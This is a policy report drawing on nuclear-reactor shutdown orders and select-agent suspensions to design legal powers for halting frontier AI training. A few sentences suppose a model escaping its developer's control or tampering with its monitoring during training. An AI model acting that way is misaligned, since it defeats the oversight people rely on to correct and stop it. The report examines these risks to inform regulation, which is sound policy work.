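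The NRC's order may allege violations, but it can also rest on "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify it. This matters for AI because a developer might follow every rule and still produce a model that nobody can control, and a regulator that could act only on violations would be unable to order a halt.

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act sets similarly broad grounds for revoking a license, including false statements in the application, failure to build or operate a plant as the license requires, and violations of the act or the NRC's rules. The NRC may also revoke a license if it learns something that would have justified refusing the original application, even if the licensee has done nothing wrong.

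NRC orders can apply to individuals as well as to the company named on a license. In 1995, an NRC order immediately barred James L. Shelton, the president and radiation safety officer of an industrial radiography company, from NRC-licensed activities. North Carolina, an Agreement State, had licensed his company.

The NRC's 2017 *Order Modifying License* made the metals company Fansteel a co-licensee, with immediate effect, for a contaminated site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, where Fansteel had extracted rare metals until 1989. Its subsidiary FMRI already held the license. In July 2017 FMRI had told the NRC that it had no money left for the site's health and safety costs, and that contaminated water would soon go untreated and reach the Arkansas River. The NRC found that Fansteel controlled FMRI in practice and had diverted money meant for compliance. Fansteel was bankrupt, but the NRC relied on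 an exception that lets regulators enforce safety law against bankrupt companies.

The Muskogee order required work instead of stopping it. The two companies had to keep treating the water and securing the site, and to report within five days on what they had done. A halt to AI training could present a similar problem, because a developer that ran out of money during the halt would still have model weights that somebody needed to guard. An order to stop training might therefore also have to require continued security, and it might have to bind a parent company or the data center's owner.

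### One order, part by part

NRC staff have a form, *Order Modifying License*, for immediately effective orders to reactor licensees. The first part identifies the plant and the license. The second part sets out the facts, and its sample wording refers to an investigation that "is still ongoing", so the agency can act on what it has found so far.

The third part justifies the order. The official who signs it declares that he or she lacks "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate in compliance with the rules and that the public will be protected. Reasonable assurance of adequate protection is the standard the NRC applies when it licenses a plant, so the declaration means that the basis for the license is gone. It is easier to show a lack of assurance than to show that an accident is likely. The standard also suits cases in which a licensee has misled inspectors, because the NRC may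 then no longer know whether the plant is safe.

To make the order effective immediately, the official must also find, under section 2.202, either that the public health, safety or interest requires it or that the violation or the conduct behind it was willful. The form's sample wording uses the first ground and ties it to the significance of the violation. The official must give reasons for both the order and its immediate effect, because an order can be justified without being urgent.

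The fourth part of the form cites the legal authority and lists what the licensee must do or stop doing. It also allows a senior NRC official to relax or rescind any condition if the licensee shows "good cause". The form does not define good cause or provide a separate place to list what the licensee must do before restarting. An AI statute could improve on it by requiring each halt order to list the conditions for restarting. Anthropic had no such list when it negotiated the return of Fable 5.

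The last part gives the licensee 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and to request a hearing. The NRC can set a different period, and gave Fansteel 30 days. Anyone else the order harms may request a hearing too. If nobody does, the order becomes final when the period ends. An answer or a hearing request does not suspend an immediately effective order, but the licensee can separately argue that the NRC lacks adequate evidence for it.

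### When the licensee gets a warning first

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, at 5 U.S.C. 558(c), a federal agency must usually give a licensee written notice of the facts or conduct that might justify suspending or revoking its license before doing so. The agency must also give the licensee a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying. The agency can skip these steps if the conduct was willful or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act expressly applies this provision to the revocation of nuclear licenses.

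These exceptions closely match the two grounds for immediate effect in section 2.202. When an NRC official finds that public safety requires an order to take effect immediately, the same facts will usually explain why the licensee got no warning. Willfulness is sufficient even without an emergency, so a company that deliberately falsifies its records can lose the chance to correct the violation even if the plant is currently safe, presumably because the NRC has little reason to trust its promise to do better.

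The provision protects anyone who holds a license, which the Administrative Procedure Act defines to include registrations and other approvals, so it also covers select-agent laboratories. It would not cover AI developers if Congress created a power to halt training without first requiring permission to train. The new statute would then have to specify when a developer gets a warning and when the government can skip it. Otherwise, developers would have to rely on constitutional due process, which is much less specific.

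### Courts and penalties

An order legally binds the licensee, but the NRC may need a court's help if the licensee defies it. Section 232 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General ask a federal court for an injunction against violating the act, an NRC rule or an NRC order. The government can do this before a violation occurs if the Commission believes someone is about to commit one. An injunction is also useful against a person who has no license to suspend. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks punishment for contempt of court.

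Financial penalties work more indirectly. Section 234 authorizes fines of up to $100,000 per violation, a figure the NRC adjusts for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Willful violations can also be crimes. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, against 73 in 2024. Those totals include fines, notices of serious violations, and orders, so they don't show how often the agency stopped work.

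Fines of this size might not deter a frontier AI developer. Even at $1 million a day, a hundred-day violation would cost $100 million, which a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue could afford. Because the company could choose to pay the fine and continue working, an AI law would also need a court-backed order.

### Taking the material or the plant

When the NRC revokes a license, section 186 also lets it immediately take back all the special nuclear material the licensee holds. If it finds the case extremely important to national defense and security or to public health and safety, it can take the material, or enter and operate the facility, before the usual administrative procedures. The government must pay just compensation for its use of the facility.

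Section 188, by contrast, is meant to keep a plant running after its operator loses the license. If the NRC finds that the public convenience and necessity or the government's production program requires continued operation, it can order the government to take possession of the plant and run it. The NRC must first consult the state or federal agency that regulates the plant's services, and the owner again receives just compensation. The drafters evidently saw that a regulator might hesitate to revoke a license if doing so would cut off a city's electricity.

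Recapture works well for plutonium because a company cannot keep using plutonium it no longer has. Model weights can be copied, so seizing one set would achieve little if the developer had another. Taking control of the chips would be more like recapturing nuclear material. Section 188 is a closer model for inference than for training, because hospitals or government agencies may depend on inference, while nobody outside the company uses training from day to day.

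Under section 108, if Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists, the NRC may suspend any license when it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. It may also recapture nuclear material or order the operation of a licensed facility, and the government must pay for any resulting damage. The licensee need not have broken a rule or created a hazard. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) repeats the section 108 power in section 50.54(d) and makes most of section 50.54 a condition of every power-reactor operating license.

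Section 108 takes effect only if Congress makes the declaration, which is a serious restraint. Presidents often declare national emergencies under other statutes, but those declarations would not activate section 108. Congress last formally declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the act. An AI law with the same trigger would be hard to abuse, but probably too slow for a model that had just escaped its developer's control.

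### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. As of July 9, 2026, the NRC had not weakened the core of either stop power in its published rules. Section 50.36 still required operators to shut down a reactor that exceeded a safety limit and to get NRC authorization before restarting it. That section was last amended in December 2024. The NRC amended section 2.202 on March 30, 2026, the day it published Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules for nuclear plants. As of July, section 2.202 referred to Part 53 licenses but kept the broad grounds for an order, the power to make an order effective immediately, and the 20-day period for an answer.

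Other changes to Part 2, which contains the agency's procedural rules, mostly concern hearings. In a November 2025 final rule, the NRC rescinded some provisions on hearing management, formal adjudications and claims for damages against the agency. The NRC considered them duplicative or inconsistent with statutes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In April 2026, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) allowed more flexibility in conducting hearings that the law requires in some licensing cases.

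The NRC proposed its largest procedural change in March, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). The final rule applies to contested proceedings that the agency announces on or after December 3. It creates three hearing schedules, intended to finish even the more complex cases in roughly 11 to 13.5 months. The schedules do not apply to enforcement proceedings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rewrite of the rules has therefore focused on approving work faster. If quicker reviews miss more problems, the NRC will have to rely more on its power to stop work afterward.

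The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could indirectly affect that power. Power Magazine's summary of the major provisions does not mention section 50.36, but the proposal would set new thresholds for deciding which accidents a plant's design must address. Some limiting conditions for operation depend on those accidents. If the new thresholds excluded some accidents, future reactors might have fewer conditions that could force a shutdown.

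The July proposal would also set new thresholds for the design changes the NRC can demand at certain plants during construction and operation. Section 2.202 already requires orders modifying licenses for such plants to follow the rules on design changes, unless the licensee consents. A higher threshold could make it harder for the agency to order a safety improvement, but it would not necessarily prevent a suspension. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1, gives February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. It lists a separate rule on microreactors (very small reactors) for January 26. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) includes Parts 2 and 50 among the many parts the microreactor rule would affect.

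## What the NRC's shutdown record shows

The NRC has seldom ordered a large reactor to shut down. One of the longest shutdowns it has supervised, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, began without an order. The best-documented cases show what triggered each shutdown, how quickly the agency acted and what the owner had to do before restarting the reactor.

### Five reactors and one arithmetic error

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of a mistake in a computer program. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program to check that pipes in the reactors' safety systems would survive an earthquake.

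An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically. Engineers calculate the load from each separately and then combine the two. Stone & Webster's program added the loads with their signs, so loads of 3 and minus 4 units gave a combined load of only 1. In a real earthquake the two loads may come at different moments, and then they don't cancel. Accepted methods either add the loads without their signs, which gives 7, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5. Adding with signs is acceptable only in a far more complex analysis that follows the loads over time, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979).

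The mistake mattered because a single earthquake could break a pipe carrying the reactor's cooling water and also disable the emergency systems meant to cope with the break. Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, estimated that each site had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an earthquake stronger than the plants were designed for. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* adds that such estimates can vary more than tenfold, depending on the assumptions.

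The NRC acted five days after learning the cause of the problem at a meeting on March 8. On March 9 it learned that the other four reactors were affected, and Beaver Valley's owner suspended power operation. NRC staff spent the weekend in Stone & Webster's Boston office reviewing designs and calculations, and Denton signed the orders on Tuesday. The order for Surry 1 took effect immediately. It gave the owner 48 hours to bring the reactor to cold shutdown, in which the cooling water is below boiling point, and required the owner to "show cause" why the reactor should not stay shut down until the company had redone the calculations and made any necessary repairs.

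The NRC had taken more than four months to reach that understanding. Beaver Valley's owner first reported a design error on October 26, 1978, and in December it mentioned that two programs gave different results, without explaining why. According to the NRC's notice on the episode, the agency repeatedly asked the owner and Stone & Webster for the reason but made no progress because it did not have the actual computer runs. An AI regulator that saw only a developer's summaries of its tests could lose months in the same way, even if the law let it act quickly afterward.

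To restart, the owners had to repeat more than 200 computer runs, and Stone & Webster's engineers had to review each one in detail. The NRC tested the replacement programs on sample problems that Brookhaven National Laboratory had solved independently. It also gave each plant its own review team, and the commissioners made the final decision. Under an early best-case NRC schedule, Maine Yankee would have been running by the end of April and the others by early June. The NRC instead lifted Maine Yankee's order on May 24, Beaver Valley's and FitzPatrick's in August, and Surry 1's on August 22. Surry 2 was still out of service for other repairs.

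Maine Yankee restarted first, partly because the error affected only 19 lines of piping. The NRC had initially believed that it affected much of the plant's piping. While the plant was shut, a minor earthquake shook it, and Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* joked that for once the NRC had guessed right. The earthquake did no damage, but it was too weak to reveal much about how the pipes would have fared in a strong one.

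### The same error at other plants

By October 1979 the NRC had found the same faulty method in calculations for 25 licensed reactors, including the original five. It did not order any of the other 20 to shut down. The owner of the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina stopped them voluntarily. For Salem 1 in New Jersey, the NRC used a letter instead of an order. Indian Point 3 in New York was already down for refueling and had to finish the work before it restarted. At Pilgrim in Massachusetts, the owner found separate faults in devices that brace the pipes, and the plant's technical specifications required a shutdown. The remaining 15 had the error in a more limited set of pipes, and the NRC let them run while their owners redid the calculations.

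A list of formal orders would therefore include only five of the ten reactors that were out of service in connection with this review. It would also overstate the orders' effect, because two of the five were already shut down when the orders arrived, Beaver Valley by its owner's choice and Surry 2 for steam generator repairs. The orders stopped at most three reactors and barred the owners of the other two from restarting them.

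The accident at Three Mile Island two weeks later raised doubts about the agency's consistency. Senator Hart asked why the NRC had shut five reactors within days over a hypothetical earthquake but let some reactors of the same make as Three Mile Island's keep running after a real accident. The NRC replied that one earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the protection against it, while a repeat of Three Mile Island would need several things to go wrong in a particular order. It had also lowered that risk by retraining operators and changing equipment settings. The distinction was reasonable, but within a few weeks, after a further review, the staff's recommendations led to the temporary shutdown of all the other reactors of that make.

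Critics see the same inconsistency in later decisions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019), the NRC let the two Diablo Canyon reactors in California keep running with unresolved earthquake problems, although in 1979 it had ordered plants with similar problems, including Beaver Valley, Maine Yankee and Surry, to shut down. Neither those orders nor the rules behind them required the agency to treat later plants the same way.

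### Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Peach Bottom

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened in Unit 2, but the NRC kept the neighboring Unit 1 shut until 1985. It required a public hearing before any restart, scheduled for fall 1980, on whether Unit 1 should run again and on what conditions.

Most of the issues concerned the managerial, financial and technical resources of the owner, General Public Utilities, according to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The commissioners first agreed to review any appeal of the licensing board's restart decision themselves, bypassing a slower appeal board, but they reversed themselves in August 1983. The fine for the accident was $155,000, the legal maximum. Six years without the output of a working reactor must have cost the owner far more, even though the shutdown was meant for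 safety, not punishment.

In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania to shut down after operators had slept on duty. The cause was again the people running the plant rather than its equipment, which makes it harder to decide when a plant may restart. The NRC has to judge whether the company's managers have become trustworthy, and it can't settle that by rerunning a calculation and comparing the answer with a limit.

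### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC did not issue

In 2001 the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks in metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the reactor vessel head. The head is the thick steel lid on the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. If a cracked nozzle broke off and shot out, cooling water would escape through the hole. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

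Davis-Besse had to shut down for a thorough inspection. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to stop the plant for refueling. The company had told the NRC that an earlier shutdown could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002).

The case for an early inspection was strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that the plant would meet only one of the agency's five safety principles if it ran past December without an inspection. They drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners on November 21.

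About a week later the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether it could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official later described the measures as "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the operator other regular duties as well.

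The plant shut down in February. On March 7, FirstEnergy discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the coolant, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining and the backup systems had both failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

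On March 13 the agency issued a confirmatory action letter, whose steps included getting NRC approval before restarting, according to an NRC inspection report (2002). FirstEnergy replaced the head, and the agency placed the plant under a special oversight process for shut reactors with performance problems. Concerns about the company's safety culture, meaning whether managers put safety ahead of production, helped delay the restart. When the NRC approved the restart in March 2004, it required FirstEnergy, among other conditions, to commission an independent assessment of that culture every year for five years.

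### Whether money decided it

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The Inspector General thought the decision was consistent with one of the NRC's performance goals at the time, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden, but contrary to the aim of timely inspections. The agency had talked about costs differently in 1979. The Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press story, put the lost capacity at 4,107 megawatts and reported that the NRC was not allowed to consider the economic effects of its safety actions.

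NRC chairman Richard Meserve (2003) replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. They rejected four of the Inspector General's five findings and accepted part of the fifth. Meserve wrote that the agency considers regulatory burden only after it is satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that running the reactor until February 16 raised no significant safety concern. The August request had also expressly let owners justify a later date.

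The staff may have been less united than their reported unanimity suggests. Steven Long, an NRC staff member, told the commissioners that he was one of three people who had voted, by a show of hands, to issue the order, and that managers at the meeting substantially outnumbered technical reviewers. The Inspector General's report described two votes, so the staff may have split over the order and still agreed about the safety of the later date. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the finding about money, because the NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision. FirstEnergy clearly wanted to avoid an extra shutdown, and the NRC bargained over the date, but there is no proof that anyone at the agency knowingly compromised safety to save the company money.

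An AI agency would face the same suspicion whenever it agreed to a later or smaller halt than its staff had proposed. Giving written reasons at the time of the decision would be a simple safeguard. The NRC gave FirstEnergy its assessment a year after the decision, and the assessment did not fully explain how the plant had met the safety principles.

### How much proof the NRC wanted

The Inspector General also found that the NRC had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the agency needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown but could not get it until the plant shut down. The Union of Concerned Scientists had warned that an agency with that standard would probably never issue a shutdown order.

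Meserve denied that such a standard existed. He said the staff would have needed to establish a leak only if the order alleged a violation of the technical specifications, and the draft order rested on a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. He was right about the law, since an NRC order can rest on a potentially hazardous condition alone. But the Inspector General reported that the director of the NRC's reactor office had said he never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve answered that no senior official remembered the director raising such doubts, and that the agency would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date.

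The NRC staff also had no guidance on when to order a shutdown. They borrowed guidance for deciding whether to approve license changes, which did not explain how to weigh the five safety principles or what to do if a plant failed some of them. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

The agency's risk estimate did not settle the matter either. NRC staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant, and used FirstEnergy's estimate of a roughly 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the core. Together, these put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under the borrowed guidance, the NRC would generally refuse a license change that raised the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 or more, and the estimate was about five times that threshold. Agency officials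 thought the risk acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, during which the added chance of core damage was about 1 in 200,000. But the NRC's guidance on relaxing technical specifications suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, ten times lower.

NRC officials told GAO that the agency had at other times allowed much higher risks at other plants, and they disputed that they had used the figure of 1 in 200,000. In a formal reply to the draft report, the NRC (2004) complained that GAO had not given a balanced account of the agency's actions. GAO's consultants objected to the calculation itself, because it left out corrosion altogether and ignored uncertainty so large that the estimate was of questionable value.

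The technical specifications should have forced a shutdown faster than any order could, but they failed too. They allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. A separate limit allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the vessel head and its nozzles. The plant was violating this limit, but nobody could confirm that while the reactor was running.

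The NRC's best defense is that it judged the nozzles correctly. The cracks were of the size and type its staff had predicted, and Meserve thought it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticize the decision over corrosion that nobody then knew about. This defense is fair to the staff who weighed the risk from cracks, but less convincing for the agency as a whole, which had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. A 1994 NRC memo concluded that a leak through a cracked nozzle could corrode the vessel head, but set the issue aside because some analyses suggested the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

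A shutdown order in December would have uncovered the hole only about seven weeks earlier. The NRC's greater failure came in the years before, when it rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected the plant less. Its inspectors had seen boric acid on the vessel head but had not recognized what it might mean.

An AI regulator might suspect that a model in training had tampered with its monitoring, but be unable to check without pausing the run and isolating the system. A law that required proof of tampering before a pause would recreate the Davis-Besse problem. Congress could instead authorize a short halt for inspection on reasonable suspicion, and require stronger evidence to extend it.

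### Small licensees

Most holders of nuclear materials licenses are much smaller than a power company, and the NRC seems more willing to issue immediate orders against them and their staff. In a typical smaller case, the NRC licensed a New Jersey clinic, Newark Medical Associates, in September 1996 to use radioactive drugs for medical imaging. The application named a doctor, Gerard Moskowitz, as the clinic's radiation safety officer and the only person authorized to use the material. Moskowitz had never worked with the clinic and did not know it had named him until the NRC told him in February 1997.

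The agency's order, in the Federal Register (1997), immediately barred the clinic's owner, Magdy Elamir, from all NRC-licensed work. He had to stop any licensed work he was doing elsewhere and give that employer a copy of the order. The NRC published the order in August, more than six months after the inspection that exposed the problem, while its investigation was still under review. Even an order that takes effect immediately can therefore come long after the agency finds the problem.

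The same issue of the Federal Register carried another ban that took effect immediately, on a former chemist at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The case involved a cooling-water sample that the plant's technical specifications required every 24 hours. The NRC barred the chemist from licensed work, but the order did not shut the plant's reactors. When one person is at fault, banning that person deals with the problem at much less cost than closing a plant. An AI agency might want a similar power over an executive who lied to it, if the rest of the company could be trusted to continue safely.

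The NRC has also suspended materials licenses, as in its *Order suspending license 34-20347-02 (effective immediately)*. In another case, it temporarily suspended a general license for small quantities of source material. GAO noted that the agency would not ordinarily suspend a license over a failure to meet a requirement unless the failure was willful and the licensee had not adequately corrected it. The Newark case seems to fit, since the evidence indicated that Elamir had acted deliberately. The licensee's size probably matters too, because shutting a clinic's imaging service does not threaten a state's electricity supply, and a small firm has less money for a long legal fight.

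Frontier AI developers are more like the power companies than the clinics. They have expensive lawyers and influential customers, and officials may worry about what a halt would do to the economy or to competition with China. Frequent orders against clinics would be poor evidence that an agency would stop such a company.

### How often and for how long

| Reactor | Trigger | What kept it shut | Speed | Length of stop | Condition for restart |
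| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine Yankee, 1979 | Error in earthquake calculations | Immediately effective order | 5 days after the NRC learned the cause, with 48 hours to comply | About 10 weeks | New calculations and any repairs |
| Beaver Valley 1, 1979 | Same | Owner's decision on March 9, then an order | 1 day after the NRC learned the cause | About 5 months | Same |
| FitzPatrick, 1979 | Same | Immediately effective order | As at Maine Yankee | About 5 months | Same |
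| Surry 1, 1979 | Same | Immediately effective order | As at Maine Yankee | Just over 5 months | Same |
| Three Mile Island 1, 1979 | Accident in Unit 2 | NRC requirement of a hearing before restart | Shut since the spring of the accident | About 6 years | Commission approval after the hearing |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Suspected nozzle cracks, then severe corrosion | Agreed shutdown, then a confirmatory action letter | Almost 3 months after the NRC drafted an order | About 2 years | Repairs, better management and NRC approval |

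The stops were shortest when the NRC could say precisely what the owner had to fix. In the 1979 shutdowns, the owners had to redo a defined set of calculations and repair anything that did not pass, and even the quickest took ten weeks. At Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, the NRC also had to decide whether it trusted the company. A developer under a federal halt would probably wait longer than OpenAI did in its voluntary pauses of 2026, especially if the regulator doubted its management.

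Formal shutdown orders to large reactors are rare, but they can cover several plants at once. The five reactors ordered shut in March 1979 were among 70 licensed plants. In July 1983 the NRC ordered another five to shut within 30 days so that their owners could inspect cooling pipes for cracks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Each time, the same technical problem had turned up at several plants. An agency might likewise have to halt several AI developers at once if they all relied on the same flawed security tool.

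A count of shutdown orders greatly understates how often the NRC's power keeps reactors shut. It would omit Davis-Besse, which was out of service for two years, and Millstone, Salem and Cooper, whose owners had shut them in the 1990s and needed the agency's agreement to restart. The owner of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts shut it on October 1, 1991, after learning what the NRC staff were about to recommend, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*. That shutdown was legally voluntary, but the owner might well have kept the plant running if the agency had had no power to close it.

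This makes the record hard to interpret. A year with no shutdown orders might mean that the plants were safe, that their owners gave in whenever the agency pressed them, or that officials were too reluctant to act. The NRC's yearly enforcement totals don't show which. An AI law could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to report every pause that a developer agreed to at its request, along with the reason and the condition for restarting.

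## How select-agent registrations are suspended, and how often

The Federal Select Agent Program's rule is much shorter than the NRC's. Under 42 CFR 73.8, the CDC may deny, suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration on any of four grounds. The rule does not specify when to suspend and when to revoke, so officials decide with the help of published guidance, which also covers milder responses.

### The four grounds

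The CDC can suspend a laboratory's registration if the laboratory, its responsible official, or anyone who owns or controls it is a "restricted person" under 18 U.S.C. 175b, such as a convicted felon. The CDC does not have to show that this person mishandled anything.

The CDC can also act if any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects one of the same people of committing a federal crime of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a group that engages in terrorism or intentional crimes of violence, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The text, as given in FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, does not require a charge or conviction. The CDC can therefore act on intelligence that prosecutors might never be able to use in court, but a laboratory may struggle to rebut a suspicion based on secret evidence. A similar ground in an AI law would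 help if the FBI suspected a developer's chief executive of working for a foreign government, but it would not apply to a dangerous model built by a company whose people were not under such suspicion.

The other two grounds concern the work. The CDC can suspend a laboratory's registration for not meeting the program's requirements. As written, this ground is very broad, because the requirements extend to details such as the names in an emergency plan. The CDC can also suspend a registration when it determines that this is necessary to protect public health and safety, even if the laboratory has followed every rule. It could therefore stop an experiment that turned out to be far more dangerous than expected. The NRC has a similar power over potentially hazardous conditions.

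The Department of Agriculture has two parallel rules, 7 CFR 331.8 for threats to plants and 9 CFR 121.8 for threats to animals. They differ from the CDC's rule mainly in what they protect. The plant rule, in eCFR's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, allows suspension when necessary to protect "plant health or plant products", and the animal rule, in LegalFix's *Section 121.8*, covers animal health and animal products. The department can therefore stop work that threatens only a crop or a herd. Congress would also have to choose which harms justify halting AI training, since a model that could disrupt the banking system might not endanger anyone's health.

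### What the laboratory must do

A suspended laboratory must immediately stop all use of every agent that the order covers, even if it appeals. It must also immediately secure those agents against theft, loss and release, and follow any instructions about what to do with them, such as transferring or destroying them.

These duties would fit AI fairly well. A select agent in a locked freezer and model weights on a disconnected disk are both inactive, so the owner can keep them while the government decides what to do. An order to destroy would be harder to apply to AI, because inspectors can watch a laboratory sterilize its last vial but would have trouble confirming that a developer had deleted its last copy of a model.

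### How inspectors grade what they find

Inspectors sort violations, called departures, into three levels of severity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* describes a serious departure as an immediate threat to health, agricultural products or the security of the agents, or as a sign that the laboratory needs systemic improvement. Examples include finding select agents in an unregistered room, running a restricted experiment without approval, keeping records too poor to show whether anything is missing, and refusing to let inspectors in.

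Moderate departures, such as a false ceiling that an intruder could get through without special tools, could become threats if the laboratory doesn't correct them. Low departures are mostly faulty paperwork and minor lapses, such as copying errors in an inventory or a missed emergency drill. Repeated low departures can lead to enforcement, because the program sees repetition as a sign that the laboratory's safety culture is weakening.

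The examples would be useful to an AI agency because they let laboratories know in advance roughly what will get them stopped. Under them, a failure of accounting also counts as a danger in itself, so if a laboratory cannot account for its vials, the program does not have to prove that one was stolen. An AI agency could treat a developer the same way if the developer had lost track of who could copy its weights or had switched off the logs of what its models do.

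### From a correction plan to revocation

Most inspection findings lead only to a report and a request to fix the problem. If a laboratory has a history of problems, the program may inspect it more often. When the failures are systemic but the danger is not imminent, the program can offer a corrective action plan, in which the laboratory sets out what it will fix and by when, and reports on its progress. Joining is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines has 30 days to fix every problem or face suspension or revocation. Plans can last for years, and one of the two laboratories with a plan in 2024 had started it in 2020.

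If a problem is dangerous but confined to one part of the laboratory, officials can send an "immediate action letter", which may stop one scientist's work, the use of one room, or work with one agent. A "cease and desist letter" suspends the whole institution. The guidance reserves this letter for imminent danger, though its examples also include systemic failure to keep records and refusal of an inspection without reasonable justification. A laboratory with no responsible official must also stop work until the program approves a new one.

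Revocation is for laboratories that are unwilling or unable to comply and either present a threat or cannot keep their agents secure even in storage. The choice between a limited stop, a full suspension and a revocation often depends on how far the same kind of problem has spread:

| Problem | Limited stop | Suspension of the whole institution | Revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work in unregistered rooms | One lead scientist did it | Several lead scientists or unregistered people did it | The registration itself was false, for example because the laboratory is not at the address given |
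| Poor security | The most dangerous agents lack the three required physical barriers | Theft or loss is imminent, and continued work puts the agents at risk | Theft or loss is imminent even if the agents stay in storage |
| Poor containment | A room lacks the required inward airflow | A release infects someone | The laboratory will not or cannot remove a present danger |
| Unauthorized transfers | No example given | Several transfers | Repeated shipments to an unregistered recipient |

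The program also calls some limited stops "partial suspensions", and its annual reports count these as well as full suspensions.

An AI agency would probably need the limited stop most often. It might halt one training run, or one kind of reinforcement learning, and leave a developer's other work alone. Officials might be quicker to use a limited stop because it disrupts the developer less, but it is safe only if the halted work is really separate from the rest. A laboratory can lock one room, but an AI developer may train several models on the same cluster with the same monitoring software, and a fault in that software would affect all of them.

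Officials can suspend a registration without waiting for fines or prosecutions, which are handled separately and can proceed at the same time. The Federal Select Agent Program refers every institution-wide suspension to outside investigators, usually the HHS Inspector General or the enforcement office of the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. According to the program, these offices can seek up to $250,000 per violation from an individual and $500,000 from an institution.

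The program also notifies the FBI of possible crimes and of every reported loss. It sent 9 notifications in 2018, 18 in 2019 and 18 in 2020. By the time the program published its reports for those years, the FBI had decided that 35 of the 45 needed no action, and the other 10 were pending. Of the 14 notifications in 2024, nine concerned lost agents, nearly all because of bad record-keeping, and one concerned a suspicious email. The number of notifications is therefore a poor measure of crime in these laboratories.

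### A suspension letter from 2021

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021) is an example of a full suspension. Both the CDC and the Agriculture Department directors signed the letter, which is dated March 11, 2021, and took effect that day. The group Judicial Watch obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials blacked out the laboratory's name before releasing it.

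The problem was missing and miscounted vials. The laboratory had reported discrepancies in January 2019, October and November 2020, and January 2021. Each time, its responsible official assured the program in writing that staff had been retrained. The program concluded that the failures were systemic, and cited the rules on the responsible official, training and records. The regulations allow suspension for failure to meet the requirements, so the program did not need to find that anyone had stolen a vial or fallen ill.

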